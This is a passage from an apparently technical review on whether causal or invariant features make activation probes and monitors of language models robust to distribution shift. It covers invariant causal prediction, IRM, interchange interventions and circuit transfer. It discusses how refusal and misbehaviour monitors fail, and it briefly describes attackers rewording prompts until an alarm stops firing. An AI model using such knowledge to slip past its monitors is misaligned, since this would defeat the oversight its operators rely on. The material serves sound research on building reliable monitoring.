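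The direct causes pass the test only if no environment changes how $Y$ responds to them and no hidden variable influences both $Y$ and its causes. If these assumptions fail, often no subset passes and the method reports no causes. The environments also have to vary enough. With only one environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the intersection is empty. In linear Gaussian models, the method can find every cause if each feature changes on its own in at least one environment, or if a single environment changes the noise in all the features.

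### A worked example

Take the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ with

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta$$

All the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, $\varepsilon$ has variance 1, and $\eta$ has variance $v$. $Y$ could stand for how strongly a model refuses a request, $X_1$ for the model's estimate of how dangerous the request is, and $X_2$ for its later report on whether it refused. In environment 1, $X_1$ has variance 1 and $v = 1$. In environment 2, $X_1$ has variance 3 and $v = 4$. The table gives the best linear predictor of $Y$ from each subset, with its mean squared error.

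| Features used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Same in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (error 2) | 0 (error 4) | No |
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ (error 1) | $X_1$ (error 1) | Yes |
| $X_2$ | $0.67X_2$ (error 0.67) | $0.5X_2$ (error 2) | No |
| Both | $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ (error 0.5) | $0.8X_1 + 0.2X_2$ (error 0.8) | No |

Only $\{X_1\}$ passes, so the method correctly reports $X_1$ as the cause.

Which features the method reports depends on how the environments differ. If only $v$ changed, $Y$ would have variance 2 in both environments, so the empty set would pass and the method would report nothing. If only the variance of $X_1$ changed, $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ would both pass. The method would again report $X_1$, although using both features would be just as stable and have half the error. Taking the intersection of the passing sets is a cautious way to find causes, but it can discard good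 predictors.

Stability also has a price. Suppose a developer fits both features in environment 1 and gets $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. The prediction error is $0.5\varepsilon - 0.5\eta$, so its mean square is

$$0.25(1 + v)$$

The invariant predictor always has an error of 1. The two-feature predictor has a lower error until $v$ reaches 3, but a higher one in environment 2, where its error is 1.25. Training on equal amounts of data from both environments gives a pooled predictor with weights $5/7$ and $2/7$ and an error of $(25 + 4v)/49$. Its error is lower than the invariant predictor's in both environments (0.59 and 0.84) and stays lower until $v$ reaches 6. A developer who compared these two by their average error on the source data would always choose the pooled predictor. That choice is a mistake if $v$ rises above 6 in deployment, and the pooled predictor's error grows without limit as $v$ increases.

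### Causal features on real datasets

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal features with all available features on 16 classification tasks. The data were tables about people, such as census answers, hospital records and election surveys, and each table came with a natural division into domains. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups. Using published research and a doctor's advice, they sorted the features of each task into three groups:

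- Causal features almost certainly influence the outcome, and reverse influence is hard to argue. For diabetes these included education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features include the causal ones and others that might be causes, such as obesity.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes.

They then tuned many kinds of model on each group and on all the features together, training about 42,000 models for the main results.

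In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate in both the original domain and the new one, up to error bars. When the domain changed, their accuracy fell no more than that of models using only causal features, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it identified causes in only one.

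This is what the worked example predicts when $v$ changes only a little. The causal sets were also small, with 5 of 7,491 features for the length of a stay in intensive care, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. Nastl and Hardt don't think their results contradict the theory. In their simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only after a strong shift. They also suggest why models that use all the features do so well. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them. The same holds for predicting the first token of a reply from a frozen language model's full activations.

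Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposedly causal features weren't stable. They looked at the three tasks where causal features had done worst relative to all features. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed the most, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. They conclude that some labels were wrong or that unmeasured variables influenced both features and outcome, so the earlier study didn't test the theory.

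That seems right as a defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone choose features. If experts with access to the medical and social research can't pick out stable features by thinking about causes, people working on language models are unlikely to do better, because they know much less about the inside of a model than those experts know about their subjects.

The reply also includes a simulation in which the outcome is $y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ plus noise, and $s$ flips from 1 in training to −1 in testing. A regression on $x$ alone, the feature treated as causal, then predicts better than one that also uses $\mathbf{r}$. The example shows how much a sign reversal can hurt prediction, but $\mathbf{r}$ is labelled non-causal even though the equation computes $y$ from it.

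Other work has found benefits from causal structure, mostly under shifts designed to show them. *PRISM* (2026), a study of private synthetic data, includes a simulated benchmark in which the features caused by the outcome stop being informative at test time. Predictors using the two true causes had an AUROC of about 0.72, and those using the features most correlated with the outcome had 0.49. Under a milder shift, the features caused by the outcome stayed informative, and including them helped. *CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal graph to construct new features, reports a gain on real census data. Its method kept 91.4 to 95.2% of its performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three shifts, a correlation-based method for constructing features did worse than the raw features. *CAFE* compares ways of adding features, so it doesn't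 show that removing non-causal ones helps.

An operator therefore mainly needs to know how large a shift to expect. A new state or survey year is a moderate shift, but attackers who change their wording until an alarm stops firing can alter a cue's relation to the outcome as much as they like. Against such attackers, a stable predictor is worth using despite its mediocre accuracy.

### When agreement across sources is enough

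Finding causes and finding a predictor that carries over are different goals, and a theorem by Jalaldoust and Bareinboim concerns the second. It applies to any quantity $\phi(X)$ computed from the features, including a probe's score. The test is whether the rate of positives at each value $r$ of the score is the same in every source:

$$E_{P^1}[Y \mid \phi(X) = r] = E_{P^2}[Y \mid \phi(X) = r] = \cdots$$

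Under two assumptions, the source data determine this rate in the target if and only if the score passes the test.

- Causal mechanistic stability: the source and target have the same causal graph, and any mechanism that is the same in all the sources is also the same in the target. Their example is photographs of cats and dogs taken in one room in spring and summer. If the rule for switching on the lamp was the same in both seasons, one assumes that it will be the same in autumn.
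- r-faithfulness: when the sources agree, the agreement reflects the structure of the causal graph and isn't a coincidence of the numbers.

The test is sound, meaning that any score that passes it carries over to the target. It is also complete, meaning that no score that fails it could have had a guarantee, because the first assumption always allows the target to be identical to any one of the sources. If a score of 0.9 means different things in different sources, it could have any of those meanings in the target.

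An operator can check this by drawing a probe's calibration curve separately for each source dataset. If the curves coincide and the assumptions hold, the probe will have the same curve in deployment. If the curves differ, pooling the datasets gives an average curve that may not fit any of them. Curves can also coincide because they are all flat, so the operator also has to check that the score is informative.

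Mechanistic stability is a strong assumption for live traffic. If none of the source datasets contains requests in cipher, the way users encode their requests looks like a stable mechanism, and the theorem assumes it will stay stable. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim point out that someone using economic data from the United States and China to make predictions for India may know that India resembles neither, but can't express that knowledge through this assumption. A selection diagram can represent it, and may justify using features that the invariance test would reject. In one of their simulations, a predictor derived from the diagram clearly beat the best invariant predictor, which beat training on pooled data.

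### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction selects from a list of given features. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019 for data such as images, where nobody has such a list. It learns a representation $\phi$ and a classifier $h$ on top of it, and requires that the same $h$ be the best possible one in every environment. With $R_e$ for the error in environment $e$,

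$$\min_{\phi,\,h} \sum_e R_e(h \circ \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h \in \arg\min_{\tilde h} R_e(\tilde h \circ \phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

This is very hard to solve exactly, so developers add a penalty to ordinary training instead. The penalty is large when a small change to $h$ would reduce the error in some environment. IRM is the same as ordinary training when the penalty weight is zero.

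The idea is attractive for activations because $\phi$ can be any direction in the model's internal state. In the worked example, it correctly selects $X_1$, the only useful weighted sum of $X_1$ and $X_2$ that meets the constraint. But it can fail with a different pair of environments. If the variances of $X_1$ stay at 1 and 3 but $v$ is 0.5 and 1, the best predictor from $X_2$ alone is $0.8X_2$ in both environments, so it meets the constraint. Its errors are 0.4 and 0.8, both lower than the error of 1 for $X_1$, so IRM selects $X_2$. If $v$ then rises to 4 while $X_1$ has variance 1, the error rises to 2.64. Slightly different numbers would change the weights that IRM selects but wouldn't remove the problem.

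Invariant causal prediction would have rejected $X_2$ here, because it also compares the size of the errors. A third environment would usually have exposed the problem too. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that, in the general linear case with too few environments, a predictor that uses environment-specific features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the truly invariant one. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim summarise the requirement as more environments than dimensions that vary between them. For nonlinear models, the 2020 paper constructs a classifier that almost satisfies the constraint with many environments and still fails on the target.

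*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example where each of two features yields an invariant predictor. If the training environments all come from one part of the possible range, invariant risk minimization (IRM) selects the predictor that is no better in the worst case than always predicting zero.

For classification, the constraint is also limited because it only makes the environments agree on which cases are more likely positive than not. A score could satisfy it and still mean a 60% chance of refusal in one dataset and 95% in another, which is little use to an operator who sets an alarm threshold at 90%. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose imposing the constraint at every threshold, which makes it equivalent to their invariance test, but they leave open whether this works with limited data.

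IRM hasn't done well in experiments either. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven multi-domain datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods, including IRM. Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks with enough domains to run them, and none did better on any task than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training so often wins. Data from the source domains typically isn't enough to identify the invariant features, and even when it is, those features may predict poorly in a particular target domain.

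### Why the search is hard

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ subsets, which is too many to test when $p$ is large. Peters and colleagues had yeast data covering 6,170 genes, so for each gene they wanted to explain, they used ordinary regression to pick ten candidate causes and tested only sets of up to three. This leaves 176 subsets for each gene, but the method can no longer find a cause that the regression missed.

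Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression weights in two environments, even when all relations are linear and every variance and covariance is known exactly. They did this by translating a standard logic puzzle (3SAT) into the problem. Unless P = NP, any method that always answers correctly must therefore take more than polynomial time on some inputs. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data uniquely determine the right answer. Achieving a reasonable prediction error looks easier but is also NP-hard.

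Ordinary regression has no such barrier. One can quickly find the best predictor from all the features, and fast approximations exist when only a few features matter. Gu and colleagues conclude that looking for invariance is fundamentally harder than looking for correlation.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, and real data may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a relaxed method that runs quickly when the variables have a simple enough structure. It is ordinary regression with a penalty on each feature that grows with how much the predictions involving that feature vary between environments. Increasing the penalty moves the solution smoothly from the most predictive combination of features to the causal one, so the developer can choose a point in between. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) makes a similar trade-off by searching for feature subsets whose error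 is low on average and varies little between environments.

In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the accept-or-reject tests with a probability that each feature belongs to the invariant set. This also avoids the empty intersections that they say the original method often produces. A fast approximation ran on 6,169 yeast genes without preselection and predicted the effects of gene deletions more accurately than the alternatives. A large language model's activation for one token contains about as many numbers, so the number of variables alone needn't rule out the approach.

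### What it would take to use this on activations

None of these studies used a language model's activations. The rest of this section works out what the method would need there.

Invariant causal prediction assumes that the environment does not act directly on the outcome. This holds automatically if the environments differ only in their prompts and the outcome is a frozen model's first token. The assumption that there are no hidden common causes is harder to satisfy, because an analyst who examines a dozen features leaves out the rest of the layer's activations, and some of those may influence both the chosen features and the refusal.

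Datasets, languages, prompt formats and families of attack could all serve as environments. Each environment needs both positive and negative examples. Probe training sets commonly take harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless ones from another. If those datasets are the environments, each contains only one label, so the analyst can't compare how a signal relates to the label across them. The analyst also can't define environments by the outcome or its consequences, for example by separating the conversations that users complained about.

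Balancing each dataset to half refusals and half answers gives every dataset the same refusal rate, so the empty set of features passes the invariance test and the method reports nothing. Balancing can also make the true causes fail the test. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the prompts in one dataset and 5% in another. Dropping examples until each dataset is balanced multiplies the odds of refusal for any given prompt by 0.25 in the first and by 19 in the second. The same features then predict different refusal rates, although the model treats the prompts identically.

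A more basic difficulty is that the numbers in an activation aren't the features. Networks can represent a concept as a direction that involves many coordinates. Suppose the model in the worked example doesn't store $X_1$ and $X_2$ but their sum and their difference:

$$u = X_1 + X_2, \qquad w = X_1 - X_2$$

The best predictor from $u$ alone has a weight of 0.50 in environment 1 and 0.41 in environment 2, and for $w$ alone the weights are −0.5 and −0.2. Using $u$ and $w$ together is equivalent to using both original features, which failed, as did the empty set. No subset passes, even though $(u + w)/2$ equals $X_1$, which is stable. Invariant causal prediction can find a stable feature only if it is among the candidate features.

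Researchers therefore have to identify meaningful directions first, perhaps by training probes for named concepts or by using an algorithm to split activations into recurring components. Even then, a list of 4,000 features would give about 10.7 billion sets of three to test. And if two features are nearly identical, either can replace the other in a passing set, so the intersection of the passing sets may contain neither.

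IRM could search over directions without a list, but it would need more environments than a developer is likely to have. A developer might have ten or twenty datasets, which could differ along hundreds of directions, so many combinations of directions would look invariant across the datasets by accident. Training one probe on many datasets at once is simpler, but it favours features that predict well on average, as the pooled predictor did in the worked example.

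A more modest use of invariance is to generate candidate probes and choose among them using labelled target examples, as in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*. Some candidates would use only features that look stable, and one would use every feature. In the linear setting that Kostin and colleagues study, the number of target labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the gap between their errors on the target. If $v = 9$ in the worked example, the predictor fitted in environment 1 has an error of 2.5 and the invariant one has an error of 1, so few labels are needed to identify the better predictor. If $v = 3.2$, the errors are 1.05 and 1, and telling the predictors apart takes about 30 times as many labels, but choosing the wrong one adds only 0.05 to the error.

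## Intervention experiments: are features the model uses more robust predictors?

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate features, which activations don't provide. Researchers can instead intervene on the model to find causal features, which change its output in the expected way when altered. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether causal features predict a model's behaviour better than other signals when the prompts change. The task was to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks, each with two distribution shifts.

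| Task | First shift | Second shift | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: say which of two people a sentence doesn't mention again | Chinese names | Reworded prompt | 98% → 83%, 71% |
| Prices: say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency sign | Typos | 96% → 91%, 80% |
| Cities: give a city's country | Template in another language | Two example cities from one country | 90% → 86%, 78% |
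| Exams: multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark | Options labelled Alfa, Bravo and so on | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 60%, 55% |
| Harry Potter: pretend not to know the books | Longer passages | Reworded prompt | 97% → 96%, 92% |

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

The method starts from a high-level account of how the model solves the task. For the names task, earlier research suggested that the model works out a variable $V$, which records whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. Consider two prompts:

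- Base: "Anna and Brian were working at the school. Brian decided to give a book to"
- Source: "Carla and David were working at the office. Carla decided to give a pen to"

The correct answers are Anna, the first name, and David, the second. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds $V$ from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If that part does hold $V$, the model should now answer "Brian", the second name in the base prompt. An answer of "David" would suggest that the copied part held the name itself. This operation is an interchange intervention:

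$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + RR^\top (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The columns of $R$ are the directions that hold $V$, and the components perpendicular to them keep their values from the base run. If the activations are $(2, 5)$ for the base and $(-3, 1)$ for the source, and $V$ is stored in the first number, the new activation is $(-3, 5)$.

Because nobody knows the right directions in advance, distributed alignment search learns them by adjusting $R$, with the model's weights fixed, until the swaps produce the outputs that the high-level account predicts. Huang and colleagues trained it on 10,000 pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

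### Turning the variable into a prediction

Counterfactual simulation uses the new prompt as the source. Suppose someone rewords the prompt about Carla and David, and the model still answers "David". The method copies $V$ from this run into runs on $k$ base prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model reached "David" by working out "second", each base run should switch to its own second name. If the base runs give mixed answers, the model probably didn't use its usual mechanism, and the method gives the answer a lower score:

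$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\text{output of base run } i \text{ after the swap} = \text{predicted output}]$$

The predicted output depends on what $V$ should be, which Huang and colleagues let the analyst infer from either the model's answer or the prompt. Inferring it from the prompt requires solving the task, and an analyst who can do that could check the model's answer directly.

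Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. It trains a linear classifier to tell "first" from "second" using only the directions that hold $V$, again on correctly answered prompts. The score is the probability the classifier gives to the more likely value, so an activation it can't clearly assign to either value is treated as a sign of error. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

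The study compared these methods with ordinary probes trained on right and wrong answers. Some probes read the activation at the prompt's last token, and others read the causal location, the directions that hold $V$. The study also tested output confidence, which is the average log-probability of either the first few tokens of the reply or the tokens that contain the answer.

### Results under the ten shifts

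Counterfactual simulation was the best signal on 8 of the 10 shifts, and its average AUROC was 13.84% above that of earlier methods. The table gives AUROC for seven of the shifts. The confidence column shows the best of four variants for each shift, which overstates how well confidence would work in practice, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which variant to use.

| Shift | Output confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal location | Counterfactual simulation |
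|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| Prices: currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Cities: other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| Exams: extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

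Confidence was the best predictor on the longer Harry Potter passages and close to the best on several other shifts. In the cities task, it fell behind when the shift greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied the country that both examples came from. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation had almost the same AUROC (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time, and the AUROC fell to 0.739 for confidence but was 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

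Reading from a causal location instead of the last token helped ordinary probes. The two locations are the same for exams and Harry Potter, but on the other three tasks the probe at the causal location did better on all six shifts, by 0.11 on average.

But reading from the causal location didn't make a probe robust. When the names prompt was reworded, the AUROC of the probe at that location fell from 0.914 to 0.665. A probe that read only the activations outside the causal directions scored 0.749 after the same shift. Value probing, which reads the same directions as the first probe, scored 0.804 before the shift and 0.805 after it.

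A likely explanation is that a probe trained on right and wrong answers learns whatever correlates with errors in its training prompts, even at a causal location. For example, most errors might come from unusual names in the original prompts but from confusing wording in the new ones. Value probing and counterfactual simulation test whether the model has computed the variable it needs, which matters whatever the source of the error. But value probing was also unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.603 on the cities task even without a shift.

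### How far the result reaches

Counterfactual simulation needs a high-level account of the task, and it worked best where researchers had a full one. For exam questions, they knew only how the model picks an option in a multiple-choice format, not how it does algebra or law. On these questions, it did slightly worse than confidence without a shift (0.785 against 0.810) and only slightly better with the extra option. An operator who wants to predict whether a chatbot will mislead its users has no comparable account of how the model decides.

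Huang and colleagues also kept the task itself unchanged. They deliberately altered only features that shouldn't affect the answer, so a model using the right mechanism could still succeed. In a selection diagram, $S$ would point to the wording around the task, not to the rule for a correct answer. Live traffic, however, also changes the mix of tasks. If a model reached the right answer through a different mechanism on new prompts, counterfactual simulation would probably classify that answer as wrong.

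In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied the same methods to a task with no detailed account. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The signals were used to predict whether this verdict was right. The high-level account had a single variable, the model's internal judgement of the program.

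When the programming language changed, the AUROC of an ordinary probe on Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.761 to 0.668. Value probing's AUROC fell only from 0.758 to 0.728, and across pairs of languages it beat the best non-causal signal by 0.042 on average. Random subspaces of the same size reached only 0.48 to 0.61, so the advantage came from the particular directions, not from using fewer of them. Counterfactual simulation did no better than value probing, which suggests reading the right variable can be enough.

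The advantage didn't extend much further. On gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative. When Campos and colleagues trained the signals on competition problems and tested them on practical programming tasks, every trained signal on Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.552. In the opposite direction, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, against 0.669 for confidence and 0.516 for the probe. They also had no advantage in predicting whether the program itself was correct. Where the causal methods did help, they mostly identified problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. Among programs for the same problem, value probing was no better than the ordinary probe at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

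Interchange accuracy did not reliably show which features would predict well. In some layers of gpt-oss, over 90% of swaps changed the verdict as intended, but value probing there scored 0.52 to 0.58 under a language shift, no better than random subspaces. Huang and colleagues had found that predictions generally improved with interchange accuracy, but some early-layer variables predicted errors poorly despite strongly affecting the output. The researchers suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

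### Does a mechanism found on one prompt set hold on another?

A causal feature is only useful under shift if the model keeps using it. Several studies have tested this with circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the rest is disabled. The usual measure is faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

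Here $m$ is how strongly the model favours the right answer over a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and found a separate circuit for each variant. They counted a circuit as transferring if its faithfulness on another variant was no lower than that of the variant's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers succeeded.

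Some of the failures were large. In one task, the prompt lists objects in boxes and asks what is in a particular box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

High faithfulness on a varied dataset doesn't rule out this problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box task, they found one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms. An analyst who looked only at the mixed circuit's overall score would conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way.

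Circuits with different connections can also do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models that had to copy a sequence of tokens, using rarer tokens for some circuits and more common ones for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Rai and colleagues' copying circuits also transferred in both directions in all nine pairs, so copying may be a task that models handle in only one way.

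A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) similarly found that circuits without unstable components overlapped more when the search was repeated on shifted images.

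### Causal components that depend on the prompt format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared two ways of choosing attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One method picks the heads that have the largest effect on the answer when their activations are swapped. The other picks heads whose activations are similar across prompts that involve the same concept, such as "opposite of", whether those prompts are in English, another language or multiple-choice format. In four models, the two methods' top 20 heads had at most four in common.

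The causal heads carried the prompt format along with the concept. The researchers summed the activations of each group of heads and added the result to a model processing the word "salty". With causal heads and English prompts, this raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. With causal heads and multiple-choice prompts, it raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points with English prompts and 35 points with multiple-choice prompts.

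Opiełka and colleagues steered the model rather than predicting its behaviour, so their result doesn't show that the format-independent heads would make a better monitor. It does show that a feature can drive the output and still change with the format of the prompt. The activation pattern for "give the opposite" may differ considerably between formats, so a probe trained on one format may not detect it in another.

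Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, set a stricter test for attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each group of heads he asked whether:

- removing them damages the model's performance on the task;
- a classifier can read the task from their activations;
- restoring their activations in the same prompt repairs the damage;
- moving their activations into a different prompt makes the model do the original task there.

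Several heads passed the first three tests, but none passed the fourth. In Qwen2.5-7B, restoring one head's activations at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage to arithmetic with clock times. Moving that head's activations from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised the corresponding score by 1.338. The head was therefore carrying general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add.

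These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test may have missed some heads that carry a reusable instruction. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. He confirmed that the method can transfer a known instruction into a prompt that doesn't specify a task, but he didn't confirm that it can override an instruction already in a real model's prompt.

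### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, based on Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. For refusals:

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals | Refusals can be decoded from this layer | The model uses this information to refuse |
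| Intervention | Changing the activation changes the refusal rate | This change affects refusals on the prompts tested | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | A causal model of one particular run | A different activation would have made the model refuse this prompt | The same holds for other prompts |

They then compared 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. The figure falls to 47.0% if conventional phrases don't count. Typically, a paper called a circuit "the" circuit for a task, or said that a model "encodes" something because a probe could decode it. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations under human oversight, and seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues present the result as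 a measure of how readers might misread the papers, not of how many findings are wrong.

The right-hand column of the table is the most useful for an operator. Forecasting relies on association, so a probe can forecast well on data like its training data without causal evidence. Evidence from an intervention doesn't by itself show that the forecast will hold on other data, because an intervention also tests only the prompts it was run on.

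Joshi and colleagues also argue against the pragmatic view of Nanda and colleagues (2025) that researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards the real goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks. They reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite probes on the features of sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recurring components. These probes failed under distribution shift, and they attribute this to training data that didn't determine which features should generalise.

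This objection is strong when the proxy comes from the same distribution as the training data. It is weaker when the proxy includes the shift, as the reworded prompts in the names task did. A probe that had looked good at the causal location failed on those prompts, and detecting the failure required no theory of the model's internals. Proxy tasks can't reveal failures under shifts that nobody thought to include, so for those shifts an operator does need a reason to expect the mechanism to hold.

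### Can interventions find a mechanism that isn't there?

Distributed alignment search looks for a mapping between a network's activations and the variables in a high-level algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm if the mapping can be any reversible function. Roughly, if each prompt produces a unique activation, a flexible enough mapping can compute the answer itself and then produce an activation that makes the network output it. In their experiments, mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on the names task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

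The theorem doesn't apply to the linear mappings that Huang and colleagues used. Restricting the search to linear mappings assumes that models store variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for this assumption, noting that researchers had not found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in any pretrained large language model.

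Linear mappings can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how training such a mapping can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that changes the output. They trained a mapping in a small language model to link the gender of a sentence's subject to whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. But swapping the learned feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely.

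The same thing happened with a mechanism that researchers had considered plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store the fact that the units carry a one. Swapping in "no carry" from another sum should then turn 91 into 81, and the learned feature had this kind of effect. But deleting the feature's two-dimensional subspace only reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently didn't need it. (This isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted component.)

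These searches used a slightly more flexible mapping than the standard rotation. Rotations were less successful at finding such features, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can find them too, under stricter conditions.

A parasitic feature has the same weakness as a shortcut when it is used for prediction. The model doesn't use the feature to produce the behaviour, so the correlation between them can disappear when the inputs change. Researchers can delete the feature to check whether the model depends on it, and test the signal on a dataset left out of training to check whether its predictions still hold.

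## Cross-dataset tests: where probes fail and what they had learned

Most of the evidence on whether probes still work when the distribution shifts comes from two kinds of experiment that don't intervene on the model. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a probe on one dataset, or on all but one, and score it on a dataset that wasn't used in training. In a cue-removal test, they remove from the text a cue they suspect the probe relies on, such as alarming words or a fixed prompt format. They can also keep the cue and remove the property that the probe should detect.

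A cross-dataset test measures how much worse a probe performs under a particular shift, but it doesn't explain why, because two datasets differ in many ways. Removing a cue from the inputs tests whether the probe depends on it, but not whether the cue caused the drop on a new dataset. This test can also mislead if the cue is part of the property the probe is meant to detect. For example, removing "bomb" from "how to make a bomb" removes an alarming word, but also what makes the question dangerous.

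When a probe fails on new data, it helps to train a second probe on that data and compare:

| Why the old probe failed | What a new probe does |
|---|---|
| The activations don't contain the information | Fails too |
| The activations contain it, but the old probe reads the wrong direction | Works |
| The label means something else in the new data | May work, but predicts a different property |

If the new probe works, this isn't conclusive, because it may have found a shortcut of its own. If it fails, the text itself may contain too little information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs already predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. With $R^2$ for the share of variance explained,

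$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

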